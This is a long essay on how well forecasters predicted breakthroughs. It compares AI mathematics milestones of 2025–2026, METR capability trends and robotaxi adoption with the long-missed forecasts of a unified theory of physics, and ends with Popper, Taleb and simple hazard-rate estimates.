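Tao's error may be smaller than it looks. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports him as saying that people and AI might solve the problem *by* 2050, which a proof in 2026 doesn't contradict. The Metaculus dates are medians, so the forecasters gave some chance to an early proof, and not all of them kept their forecasts up to date. But the date moved earlier twice and was still nine years too late in the last week. If forecasters had reacted fully to each piece of news, their next change would have been as likely to make the date later as earlier.

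In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems. None was a Millennium problem, and an OpenAI researcher said that the company had tried other major problems without success (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved Navier–Stokes, the question of whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). It was the first Millennium problem solved by AI. On 6 October the company released hundreds of results, including a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline begins with an announcement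 from that day and ends 41 days later with a more general version of his proof.

Even after the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In September the Russian mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky wrote in RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* that most of the remaining five might be solved within five to ten years. He did not expect all five to be solved by New Year, but said he would be glad to be wrong.

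Forecasters gave late dates partly because they believed the Riemann hypothesis needed a breakthrough. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized such problems because they were fairly sure that a solution would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Alpöge describes his proof as combining methods from distant parts of number theory, which suggests that Tao was right. But a problem that needs a breakthrough is not necessarily decades from being solved, because the wait also depends on the number and quality of attempts.

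AI had greatly increased the number of attempts. According to thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI asked one model to try about 4,000 problems for the October release, mostly with a single standard prompt, and each solution took about three hours of computing on average. Yin and Wang's formula measures the wait until the next record in attempts, so even a very long wait can pass quickly if a field makes in a week as many attempts as it used to make in a century. Someone extrapolating from the human record since 1859 would have assumed that attempts would continue at the human rate.

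The October release also shows how forecasts can fail together. The company grouped its results into 372 families, or about 9 for every 100 problems tried. Someone who had predicted that each problem would remain unsolved through the year would have been right about most of them, but the wrong predictions would all have failed on the same day and for the same reason. Testing this method against ten earlier years of mathematics would have revealed nothing wrong with it.

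The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding solutions even slightly better than the standard approximate methods guarantee is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson, in his post *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards proving it for as long as he had known her. She has since studied OpenAI's proof with Khot and other specialists and lectured on it. Before the proof, specialists disagreed about whether the conjecture was even true. The result was a surprise, but its timing error can't be measured because no widely known forecast gave a date for it.

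Proofs that come earlier than forecast are also easier to notice than problems that remain open. People looked up old forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis after Alpöge's announcement. The Metaculus page from November 2025 also gave 2072 for P versus NP, another Millennium problem, and that forecast can't be scored yet. Some low probabilities were right, too. In November 2024, 73 forecasters on the question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) gave a 1 per cent chance that an AI system would do so before July 2025, and none did.

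A few optimists did well. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200, at even odds, that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won with six weeks to spare. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI solved one first, about 20 months later. A reader in 2025 could easily have dismissed his statement as hype from a chief executive, and most of the expert panel seem to have given it little weight.

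In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the panel, put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030 at 40 per cent, about twice the median of either the experts or the superforecasters. He put the chance by 2027 at only 2 per cent, because the question followed the Clay institute's rules. The institute recognises a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Under those rules, neither Navier–Stokes nor the Riemann hypothesis can count as solved before late 2028. Mayland's 2 per cent forecast will therefore be recorded as very accurate, although AI did the mathematics in 2026.

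Mathematicians can sometimes predict accurately when a theorem will be proved. Computational Complexity's *Problem X won't be solved in MY lifetime* (2022) recalls that in 1989 the number theorist Larry Washington expected a proof of Fermat's last theorem within ten years, and Andrew Wiles published one in 1995. But by 1989 Ken Ribet had shown that the theorem would follow from another conjecture, so Washington knew of a route to a proof. He told a younger colleague that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved "in your lifetime but not in mine".

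After a surprise, forecasters can overreact. Within about a week of Alpöge's announcement, traders on real-money prediction markets raised the implied chance of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent. The blogger thezvi called this an overreaction, although he thought the old figure had been too low and had no strong opinion on the new one. He did call the price for the end of 2026 too high, which implied a 16 per cent chance of a verified answer within 37 days.

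### Smooth trends and surprising milestones

The surprises of 2025 and 2026 came while broad measures of AI's ability were rising fairly steadily. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that a model can complete. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks that models complete with a 50 per cent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A stricter version of the measure requires an 80 per cent success rate.

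The expert panel's forecasts for the stricter version again proved low. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best published result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the best published result had risen by about 84 per cent of the increase that experts expected over more than eight months.

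The experts' median forecast for reaching 8 hours was 2030, which is hard to reconcile with their short-range forecast. They expected a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months, in line with the past trend, but reaching 8 hours at the end of 2030 would then mean doubling only about every 39 months. Perhaps the experts had reasons to expect progress to slow sharply, but people often find an exponential trend easier to accept for a few months than for a few years. The superforecasters, who said 2028, implied a milder slowdown.

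The Mythos result was not a large jump by AI Impacts' measure. It slightly more than doubled the record, which is about seven months of progress at METR's rate, before subtracting the time since the previous record. As with AlexNet, the field moves so fast that a ten-year jump is almost impossible, because it would have to multiply the record by about 145,000.

Steady improvement can produce sudden success on a hard problem. If a proof needs 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete it about once in 170 attempts. At 99 per cent it will succeed in about 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent in about 90 per cent. If mistakes per step fell steadily, the share of completed proofs would stay near zero for years and then rise sharply. These numbers are only illustrative, because real systems can detect and correct mistakes,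 especially when a program such as Lean checks their work. The transatlantic speed record jumped for a similar reason, when aeroplanes became able to fly far enough to cross the ocean.

This explains why milestones surprised people even though the aggregate curves did not jump, but it doesn't make it easy to predict when milestones will occur. To predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, a forecaster would have to know how long a chain of reasoning the proof needed, and nobody knew that before the proof existed.

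Two changes in method are the most likely candidates for jumps in AI itself. One is the transformer, a design for neural networks that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and the basis of today's language models. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English–German translation, about two points above the previous best. The best score had risen from 20.7 to 26.4 since 2014, or about 1.9 points a year, so the transformer was only about a year ahead of the trend. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the transformer reduced the computing needed for a given performance by as much as almost two years of progress would. Either figure seems small for an invention on which the whole industry came to depend. Much of the transformer's value came from how well it worked in the far larger models that developers built later, which no test in 2017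 could measure.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, seem to have brought a sudden jump in scores on some tests and a faster rate of improvement on others. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which solved an average of 74 per cent of the problems on an American mathematics contest, compared with 12 per cent for the company's previous flagship. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single index. The best score on it rose by about 8 points a year until the spring of 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The first year at the new rate brought nearly two years' worth of progress at the old one, a jump of about eleven months by AI Impacts' method. Epoch AI could not show that reasoning models caused the change, though the dates roughly fit. If they did, the breakthrough mattered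 mainly because it made progress faster, and the error in a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have grown every year.

Trend lines did better on the question of when AI would match the best human forecasters. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two years (Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that extending the available results gave 2026 or 2027. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027.

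The latest results are close to that schedule. Metaculus compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. The programs trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes the summer gap as far too small to distinguish from luck. In August, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people changed his mind in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Cowen's forecast looks roughly right and Silver's much too pessimistic. However, "match" could also mean that the best program must beat the best person, and the four best individual forecasters that summer were still human.

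### Cars, robots and adoption

Forecasts about using AI in the physical world have often been too optimistic. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not begin carrying passengers in robotaxis until 2025, in one city and with an employee in each car. It still does not have a million robotaxis, so the forecast was at least six years too early.

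Brooks published his dated predictions in 2018 partly in answer to promises like this one, and he has scored them every January since. They have held up well against the promises, but they were not always right. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose their pickup and drop-off points, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. If that service counts, he was eight years too pessimistic. Brooks stresses that remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, so his prediction could still prove right under a stricter definition of "driverless".

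He also predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later counted this as correct because of ChatGPT and similar systems. His timing was good, but large language models are themselves a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge might have counted the prediction as wrong. He remains pessimistic about robots. In January 2026 he predicted that the hands of robots in real use would still be far clumsier than human hands after 2036. Robot hands need motors, sensors and physical practice, and we can infer little from progress in mathematics about how soon engineers will supply them.

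In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27 per cent of American ride-hailing trips. The expert panel's median forecast for 2027 was 7.3 per cent, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland assumed that it would double every year, reaching 2.2 per cent in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030. He guessed that other forecasters had given too much weight to the speed of AI progress, since expanding to each new city also requires satisfying regulators and building cars. He thought that AI capability could grow quickly but would take longer to put into use.

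Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release, because anyone with a browser could try it. But reorganising a company around a chatbot takes far more work than trying one. The panel's median expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, about four times the share when the panel answered in 2025. That would be quick growth, but in a decade when AI had already proved the Riemann hypothesis, people would still work 82 per cent of their hours without AI's help.

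Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that this gap will persist. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The mathematical proofs are the best example of checkable work, since Lean can check every step. Reorganising a company's accounts department is open-ended, because no program can certify that it was done well.

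Their position fits the record better than general optimism or general pessimism about AI, but it gives no dates, so almost any pace of adoption slower than that of research would fit it. It could also become less accurate if AI begins to do more of the organisational work, such as preparing applications to regulators. The ride-hailing forecasts are easier to check. If driverless cars provide about 2 per cent of American trips in 2027, the forecaster who doubled last year's figure will have been more accurate than the median expert. If they provide 7 per cent, even a forecast that carefully allowed for regulators and factories will have been too pessimistic.

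## Forecasts of a unified theory of physics

Physicists still have no unified theory, meaning one tested theory that covers gravity and the other fundamental forces, and the best-known predicted dates for finding one have passed. Many AI milestones, by contrast, arrived sooner than forecasters expected. Physicists also have no test scores or trend lines to measure their progress toward a unified theory.

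### What physicists have unified so far

Unifying two forces means showing that one set of laws governs both. In the 1860s the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell did this for electricity and magnetism, and found that light is an electromagnetic wave. A century later Sheldon Glashow, Abdus Salam and Steven Weinberg combined electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Experiments confirmed their electroweak theory, and the three shared a Nobel Prize in 1979.

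The strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, has a similar theory, called quantum chromodynamics (QCD). Together, QCD and the electroweak theory are called the Standard Model. In *Godel and the End of Physics*, Stephen Hawking (2002) called the model ugly because it depends on 24 numbers that physicists must measure rather than derive. It also leaves out gravity, which Albert Einstein's general relativity describes separately.

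General relativity, the theory of gravity, is hard to combine with quantum theory, which describes the other forces. In quantum theory a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in two places. In general relativity gravity is the curvature of space and time, and matter determines how they curve. *Quantum gravity* (Kiefer, 2023) recounts a thought experiment that Richard Feynman described in 1957. A particle in a superposition triggers a device that moves a heavy ball up or down, so the ball ends up in a superposition too. Space and time should then curve in two ways at once, which general relativity can't describe.

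The usual mathematical methods also fail for gravity. Quantum calculations often give infinite answers, but for the other forces physicists can absorb the infinities into a few quantities, such as the mass of the electron, and then measure those. For gravity they would have to measure infinitely many. Kiefer puts the quantum corrections to gravity at around one part in 10³² at the energies of the largest accelerator. Physicists can safely ignore effects that small, but they also get almost no clues to the missing theory from experiments.

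A quantum theory of gravity might describe gravity without unifying it with the other forces. Superstring theory, which replaces point particles with tiny strings in extra dimensions, is meant to describe all forces and particles. Someone who forecasts "quantum gravity" may therefore be predicting a smaller achievement than someone who forecasts a "theory of everything".

### Deadlines that passed

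In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson said at the opening of a laboratory in Chicago that most of the "grand underlying principles" of physics had probably been found. He cited another physicist's view that future truths would lie in the sixth decimal place. Within eleven years physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Max Planck and Albert Einstein had begun quantum theory and relativity. Michelson had also warned that it was never safe to say physics had no more marvels in store, but people who quote him usually leave that out. He misjudged how much remained to be found, not when it would be found, since he gave no date. The amount remaining is hard to estimate because the facts that would correct the estimate have not yet been discovered.

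On 29 April 1980 Hawking gave his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, "Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?" In the printed version he asked whether physicists might have a complete, unified theory by 2000 and answered "maybe", according to Johnston (2018), in *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics*. In a 1998 lecture at the White House, he recalled putting the chance at 50 per cent. As 2000 approached, he conceded in *The Theory of Everything* that physicists were probably not quite going to make it. The forecast date is now at least 26 years too early, but one miss is weak evidence against a forecast of 50 per cent.

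Supergravity, the theory he favoured in 1980, lost support long before 2000. In it, every kind of particle has a partner, so that their infinite energies might cancel. He said in 2002 that physicists had lost confidence in it in 1985, although nobody had shown that the infinities did not cancel. People estimated that checking would take a good graduate student 300 years, and Edward Witten, a leading theorist, had declared that string theory was the true theory and supergravity only an approximation. Physicists later concluded that both were part of a larger theory, M-theory, but nobody has found a single formulation of it that works in all situations.

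In the same 2002 lecture, Hawking doubted that a final theory existed. The mathematician Kurt Gödel had proved that no finite system of axioms can prove every result in mathematics, and Hawking suspected that no finite set of principles could describe the universe either. He added that physicists and their models are part of the universe, and that storing information takes energy, so a detailed enough model would collapse into a black hole. This may limit how precisely anyone can predict the future, but a theory could still be stated briefly and completely even if nobody could work out all its consequences. Hawking later became more hopeful again, and *The Grand Design* (2010), which he wrote with Leonard Mlodinow, presented M-theory as the unified theory Einstein had been looking for.

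Weinberg was more careful about dates. In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992) he wrote that physicists were beginning to glimpse the outlines of a final theory, but that nobody knew how many years it would take to find. He hoped for evidence from the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator then under construction in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. In 2012 physicists found the Higgs particle at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which has about a third of the energy planned for Texas. The Higgs was the last undiscovered particle in the Standard Model, and the LHC has produced no clear evidence of anything beyond the model.

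In 2000, 20 physicists bet 24 others that experiments would within ten years detect supersymmetry's partner particles, on which supergravity and superstring theory rely. They lost and owed the winners a bottle of good cognac, according to Physics World's *Michio Kaku loses superstring Nobel bet*. Treated as a poll, the bet would have implied a chance of about 45 per cent, close to Hawking's figure for a complete theory.

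In 2002 the science writer John Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that no one would win a Nobel Prize before 2020 for a unified theory of the forces, whether it involved strings, membranes or something else (Long Now Foundation, *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*, 2020). *String Theory Does Not Win a Nobel, and I Win a Bet* (Horgan, 2019) reports that the last prize before the deadline went to work on cosmology and on a planet around another star. Horgan won, and the combined stakes of $2,000 went to a conservation charity.

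Horgan thought the search for unification looked like a dead end, but he could have been wrong about that and still won. Kaku could win only if someone found a theory, experiments confirmed it, and the Nobel committee rewarded it, all within 17 years. Even the electroweak theory, which existing accelerators could test, took 12 years from Weinberg's main paper to the prize, and the Higgs particle took 49. The bet was therefore a much better test of whether confirmation was near than of whether string theory is true.

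Sceptics have lost bets in this field too. Hawking bet the physicist Gordon Kane $100 that experiments would not find the Higgs particle, and had to pay in 2012. But until physicists find a unified theory, the only forecasts of one that can be proved wrong are those that were too optimistic.

### Opinion among physicists and forecasters

Physicists disagree about which theory is the most promising. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) reports replies from 85 of the 151 participants at a 2024 conference. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,675 replies collected through the American Physical Society's magazine. Both surveys included a question about the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity. Among the candidates in the table, loop quantum gravity is a theory in which areas and volumes come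 in smallest possible units, and asymptotic safety is one in which the strength of gravity varies with energy in a way that may keep calculations from giving infinite results.

| Answer | Conference, 2024 | Magazine, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| String theory | 21% | 19% |
| Loop quantum gravity | 6% | 13% |
| Asymptotic safety | 8% | 5% |
| Other listed quantum theories | 5% | 5% |
| Gravity is not quantum | 9% | 18% |
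| Other | 27% | 12% |
| No opinion | 24% | 29% |

The magazine's survey was open to anyone who found it online, so its percentages may not represent physicists in general. Respondents could also call string theory the best candidate and still think it is probably wrong. The most important figure for a forecaster may be the 18 per cent who said gravity is not quantum, because if they are right, many theorists are looking for something that doesn't exist. Kiefer thinks combining quantum matter with non-quantum gravity would be unsatisfactory, but accepts that no logical argument rules it out.

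Neither survey asked for a date. On Metaculus' *Will there be a Nobel Prize in Physics awarded for work* (2020), 69 forecasters gave an 11.7 per cent chance of a Nobel Prize for string theory before 2050. *Will a Nobel Prize in Physics be given for progress*, a page on the forecasting site Manifold, shows two identically worded markets on whether anyone will find a theory of everything by 2040, one at 27 per cent and the other at 45 per cent. A third market gives a 77 per cent chance that a unified theory of quantum gravity will "usurp" the Standard Model before 2045. The traders may have different ideas of what counts as finding such a theory.

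### Proposing a theory and testing it

In 1998 the physicist Carlo Rovelli complained in *Strings, loops and others* of bold claims that physicists already had a convincing and comprehensive theory of nature, when no approach to quantum gravity had any experimental evidence. There is still none, mainly because quantum effects of gravity should become strong only at the Planck energy, about a million billion times the energy of collisions at the LHC. Kiefer says reaching it would take an accelerator the size of a galaxy.

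Accelerator energy is the closest thing this field has to a performance curve. The Tevatron, near Chicago, reached 1.8 trillion electronvolts in 1986, and the LHC reached 13 trillion in 2015. At that rate, accelerators would take roughly another 500 years to reach the Planck energy, even if someone could build one on that scale. The curve also describes only the equipment, so it can't be used to predict when somebody will think of the right theory.

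Physicists can sometimes test a theory without reaching the energies at which its effects are strong. In the 1970s Glashow and Howard Georgi proposed a theory, minimal SU(5), that would have unified the strong force with the electroweak force. It implied that a proton decays after about 10³² years on average. A thousand tonnes of water contains about 3 × 10³² protons, so if the theory were right, roughly three would decay every year. The Super-Kamiokande experiment in Japan, which uses a far larger tank of water, refuted the theory by showing that protons last at least 10³⁴ years on average.

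This worked because minimal SU(5) made a definite numerical prediction. Smolin (2003), in *How far are we from the quantum theory of gravity?*, saw a reasonable chance that tests of relativity at extreme energies would soon rule out at least one candidate theory. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope timed gamma rays from a burst billions of light years away and found no sign that the more energetic ones travelled at a different speed. The result ruled out some models, but it did not rule out string theory or loop quantum gravity because neither had firmly predicted a difference in speed.

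Even a definite prediction can take a long time to confirm. The table gives the wait for six predictions.

| Prediction | Made | First observed | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves, from Maxwell's theory | 1865 | 1888 | 23 |
| W and Z particles, from the electroweak theory | 1967 | 1983 | 16 |
| Higgs particle | 1964 | 2012 | 48 |
| Gravitational waves, from general relativity | 1916 | 2015 | 99 |
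| Effect of free fall on a quantum wave | 1927 | 2026 | 99 |
| Radiation from black holes | 1974 | Not yet | At least 52 |

Five of the six predictions came true, but these are famous cases, not a random sample. The three about gravity have had the longest waits, mainly because gravity is so weak.

The 2026 observation came from a team led by Ron Folman of Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Live Science's *'There is no conflict between quantum physics and gravity'* describes how the team cooled about 20,000 rubidium atoms and put each into a superposition, in which one part fell freely while magnetic forces held the other still. When the team recombined the two parts, their waves were slightly out of step, as theorists had predicted in 1927. The Brighter Side of News' *A falling quantum object just passed a century-old test of Einstein's gravity* stresses that the result neither shows that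 gravity is quantum nor unites the two theories.

A laboratory version of Feynman's thought experiment might show whether gravity is quantum. It would need objects light enough to put into a superposition but heavy enough for their gravity to be measurable. Physicists are starting with heavier objects and working toward lighter ones, and *Scientists Measure Gravitational Pull Between The Smallest Objects Yet* (Starr, 2026) reported a new record in November. Kiefer doubts that such experiments could distinguish one quantum theory of gravity from another. He expects the first evidence to come from very small effects, so Michelson's remark about decimal places may turn out to be good advice.

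Confirmation can also be quick if the evidence already exists. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. A unified theory could pass a similar test at once by giving the correct values of the Standard Model's 24 measured numbers. Nobody has done this with string theory.

A unified theory is harder to forecast than AGI for several reasons. AI researchers can plot the length of the tasks that models complete, but nobody knows what to plot for unification. When physicists moved from supergravity to string theory in 1985, they had no way to measure whether they had come closer to the answer or started again. Human brains also show that general intelligence is physically possible, whereas a unified theory may not exist in any form that people could write down. Finally, users would soon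 notice if a machine could do most professional work, but physicists might be unable to distinguish a correct unified theory from its rivals for a century.

### What AI has changed

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. According to the physics blog 4 gravitons, physicists use theories of this type, which date from 1954, for every force except gravity. The theories make extremely accurate predictions, but physicists had relied on shortcuts that mathematicians could not justify. The proof covers the "pure" theory, which contains the carriers of the strong force but no matter.

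Michael Douglas, David Gross and three colleagues assessed the proof for OpenAI and accepted it in November. They checked that its computer-verified version, about a million lines of Lean, stated the right theorem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof builds on work Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. This suggests that the main thing lacking was skilled effort, and AI can now supply a great deal of it.

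The proof settles a mathematical question about a theory that physicists already used. It doesn't unify any forces, and Witten expects it to make little difference to how physicists work. He thinks the other half of the Millennium Prize problem, showing that the theory's lightest particle has a mass, is probably "pretty far off". Terence Tao guessed "maybe 2050" for the Riemann hypothesis about a month before its proof, so a guess like Witten's deserves some caution.

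Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, disputes that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points out that the official rules exclude this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. He objects more strongly to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, that it had also proved the existence of "a unified completion of the Standard Model". This turned out to be a version of SU(5) with no Higgs field, so in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he denies that it has anything to do with the Standard Model. It also leaves out gravity. Being mathematically sound would not make the theory true, and the proton experiments had already refuted the simplest realistic theory of this kind.

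AI has also become very good at the calculations that theorists do every day. Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague built from 50 problems with unpublished solutions. Each would take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially scored nearly 90 per cent, but it also found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After these were corrected, its score rose to 49 out of 50, at less than $3 an answer. Raju plans no second version because the contributors had already given him the hardest well-defined problems they could.

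Physicists differ on how much of their work consists of such problems. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard was running 20 sessions at once, with 10 to 20 AI agents in each, when Kagan-Kans interviewed him. Daniel Harlow of MIT said he is about 95 per cent finished by the time he has a calculation to do, because most of his work is deciding what to do. Physicists submitted about 30 per cent more papers on high-energy theory from January to October than in the same months of 2025, whereas the largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8 per cent. Nobody knows how much closer the extra papers have brought them to a unified theory.

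Difficult calculations have held the field back before. In October a physicist reported that Claude had taken 10 hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year. At that rate, the 300-year supergravity calculation that Hawking mentioned would take about four months. The comparison is crude, and physicists have already done the first parts of the calculation for the most promising version of supergravity without finding any infinities. Still, a lack of time to check a theory is now a weaker reason to abandon it.

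AI can also speed up some experiments. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes one at Yale in which Claude controls laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and does a week of human work in a night. This could help with small laboratory tests of gravity, but it would not enable experiments to reach the Planck energy.

Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist in Johannesburg, thinks AI did well on Yang–Mills because the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check every line. In quantum gravity, physicists still have to choose the principles. His colleague Kevin Goldstein expects the best theoretical physicists to be machines within five years, but considers a unified theory highly unlikely in the near future because experiments can't easily reach the necessary energies. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*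 reports both views. Goldstein's two forecasts are compatible, since better theorists could find a candidate theory without being able to test it. If they found one in 2031 and it took 99 years to confirm, as gravitational waves did, confirmation would come in 2130.

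## Giving probabilities to breakthroughs that cannot be foreseen

A unified theory of physics will probably need an idea that nobody has had yet, and AGI may need one too. Forecasters can't describe such an idea, but they can estimate the chance that someone will have it within twenty years. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on a few assumptions that the evidence barely constrains.

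### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had proved that nobody can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines his argument, which he published in 1957. He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how that knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict history. The second claim rests on his view that it is logically impossible for any scientific predictor, human or otherwise, to predict its own future results, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. If a physicist could write down today the theory she will discover in 2040, she would already have discovered it.

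Popper was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its next stages. He said astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. He also accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. Popper accepted that watching trends is useful, but a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change, so it can't support an unconditional prediction. The fall in battery prices, for example, slowed sharply after 2020.

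People on both sides of the debate about AI have treated trends as laws. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how, in 1909, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005, Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90 per cent.

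Popper's argument rules out stating the content of a discovery in advance, but not estimating how often discoveries happen. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Nobody in 2025 could have written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before one was found, but forecasters could give a probability that someone would prove it by a certain year. Their dates were far too late, but Popper's argument did not make that error inevitable. The philosopher Anders Sandberg also holds, in *Popper vs macrohistory* (2021), that the critique goes too far.

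Some of the content is predictable too. Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology*, took 438 classes that the US patent office uses to label inventions and recorded when each pair first appeared on the same patent. By 2015, 63,696 of the 95,703 possible pairs had done so. A simple model, based only on how common the classes were and how similar their contexts were, had predicted 84 per cent of these combinations at some point before they appeared, and had never predicted another 12 per cent.

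However, the model counted a pair as anticipated once it ranked in roughly the top third of all pairs, which is a generous standard. At any time, about 20,000 anticipated pairs had not yet appeared together, so the model was much better at identifying which pairs might appear than when they would. Unexpected combinations had less impact on average, but Kwon and colleagues note that they occasionally led to major breakthroughs. Unexpected combinations made up about a quarter of all new combinations but two-thirds of those in Nikola Tesla's patents.

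### Whether AGI can be a black swan

The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, defines a black swan as an event with three features. It lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people afterwards invent explanations that make it seem predictable. The name comes from the Old World belief that all swans were white, which lasted until Europeans reached Australia.

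AGI could easily have an extreme impact, but it isn't outside regular expectations. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expect it this century, and companies are spending heavily to build it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI partly by whether it generated at least $100 billion in profit. Shareholders could follow progress toward that threshold in the company's accounts.

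In *On the Plumage of Birds*, an annotated version of the same prologue, Taleb adds that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. By this standard, the atomic bomb was one for most newspaper readers in August 1945 but not for the physicists who had built it. AGI could likewise be a black swan for people who had dismissed it, and its date or method could surprise even people who had expected it.

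Taleb also counts the failure of a highly expected event as a black swan. If investors were almost certain that AGI would arrive by 2030, but it needed an idea that nobody found for another fifty years, the delay could be a black swan. Hawking gave a unified theory by 2000 a 50 per cent chance, so neither outcome should have surprised him enough to count as one.

Taleb also claims that almost no notable technology came from design and planning. This fits the discovery of fission, which nobody was looking for, but the reactor, the bomb and the aeroplane came from people who had set out to build them. Taleb advises preparing for surprises instead of trying to predict them. This is sensible when preparation is cheap, but anyone deciding how much to spend on it still has to judge how likely the surprise is.

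### Hazard rates

The simplest way to make that judgement is to choose a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens if it has not happened yet. Suppose breakthroughs of the necessary kind arrive at random, once every 50 years on average. The expected number in 20 years is then 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. The chance of none is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 33 per cent.

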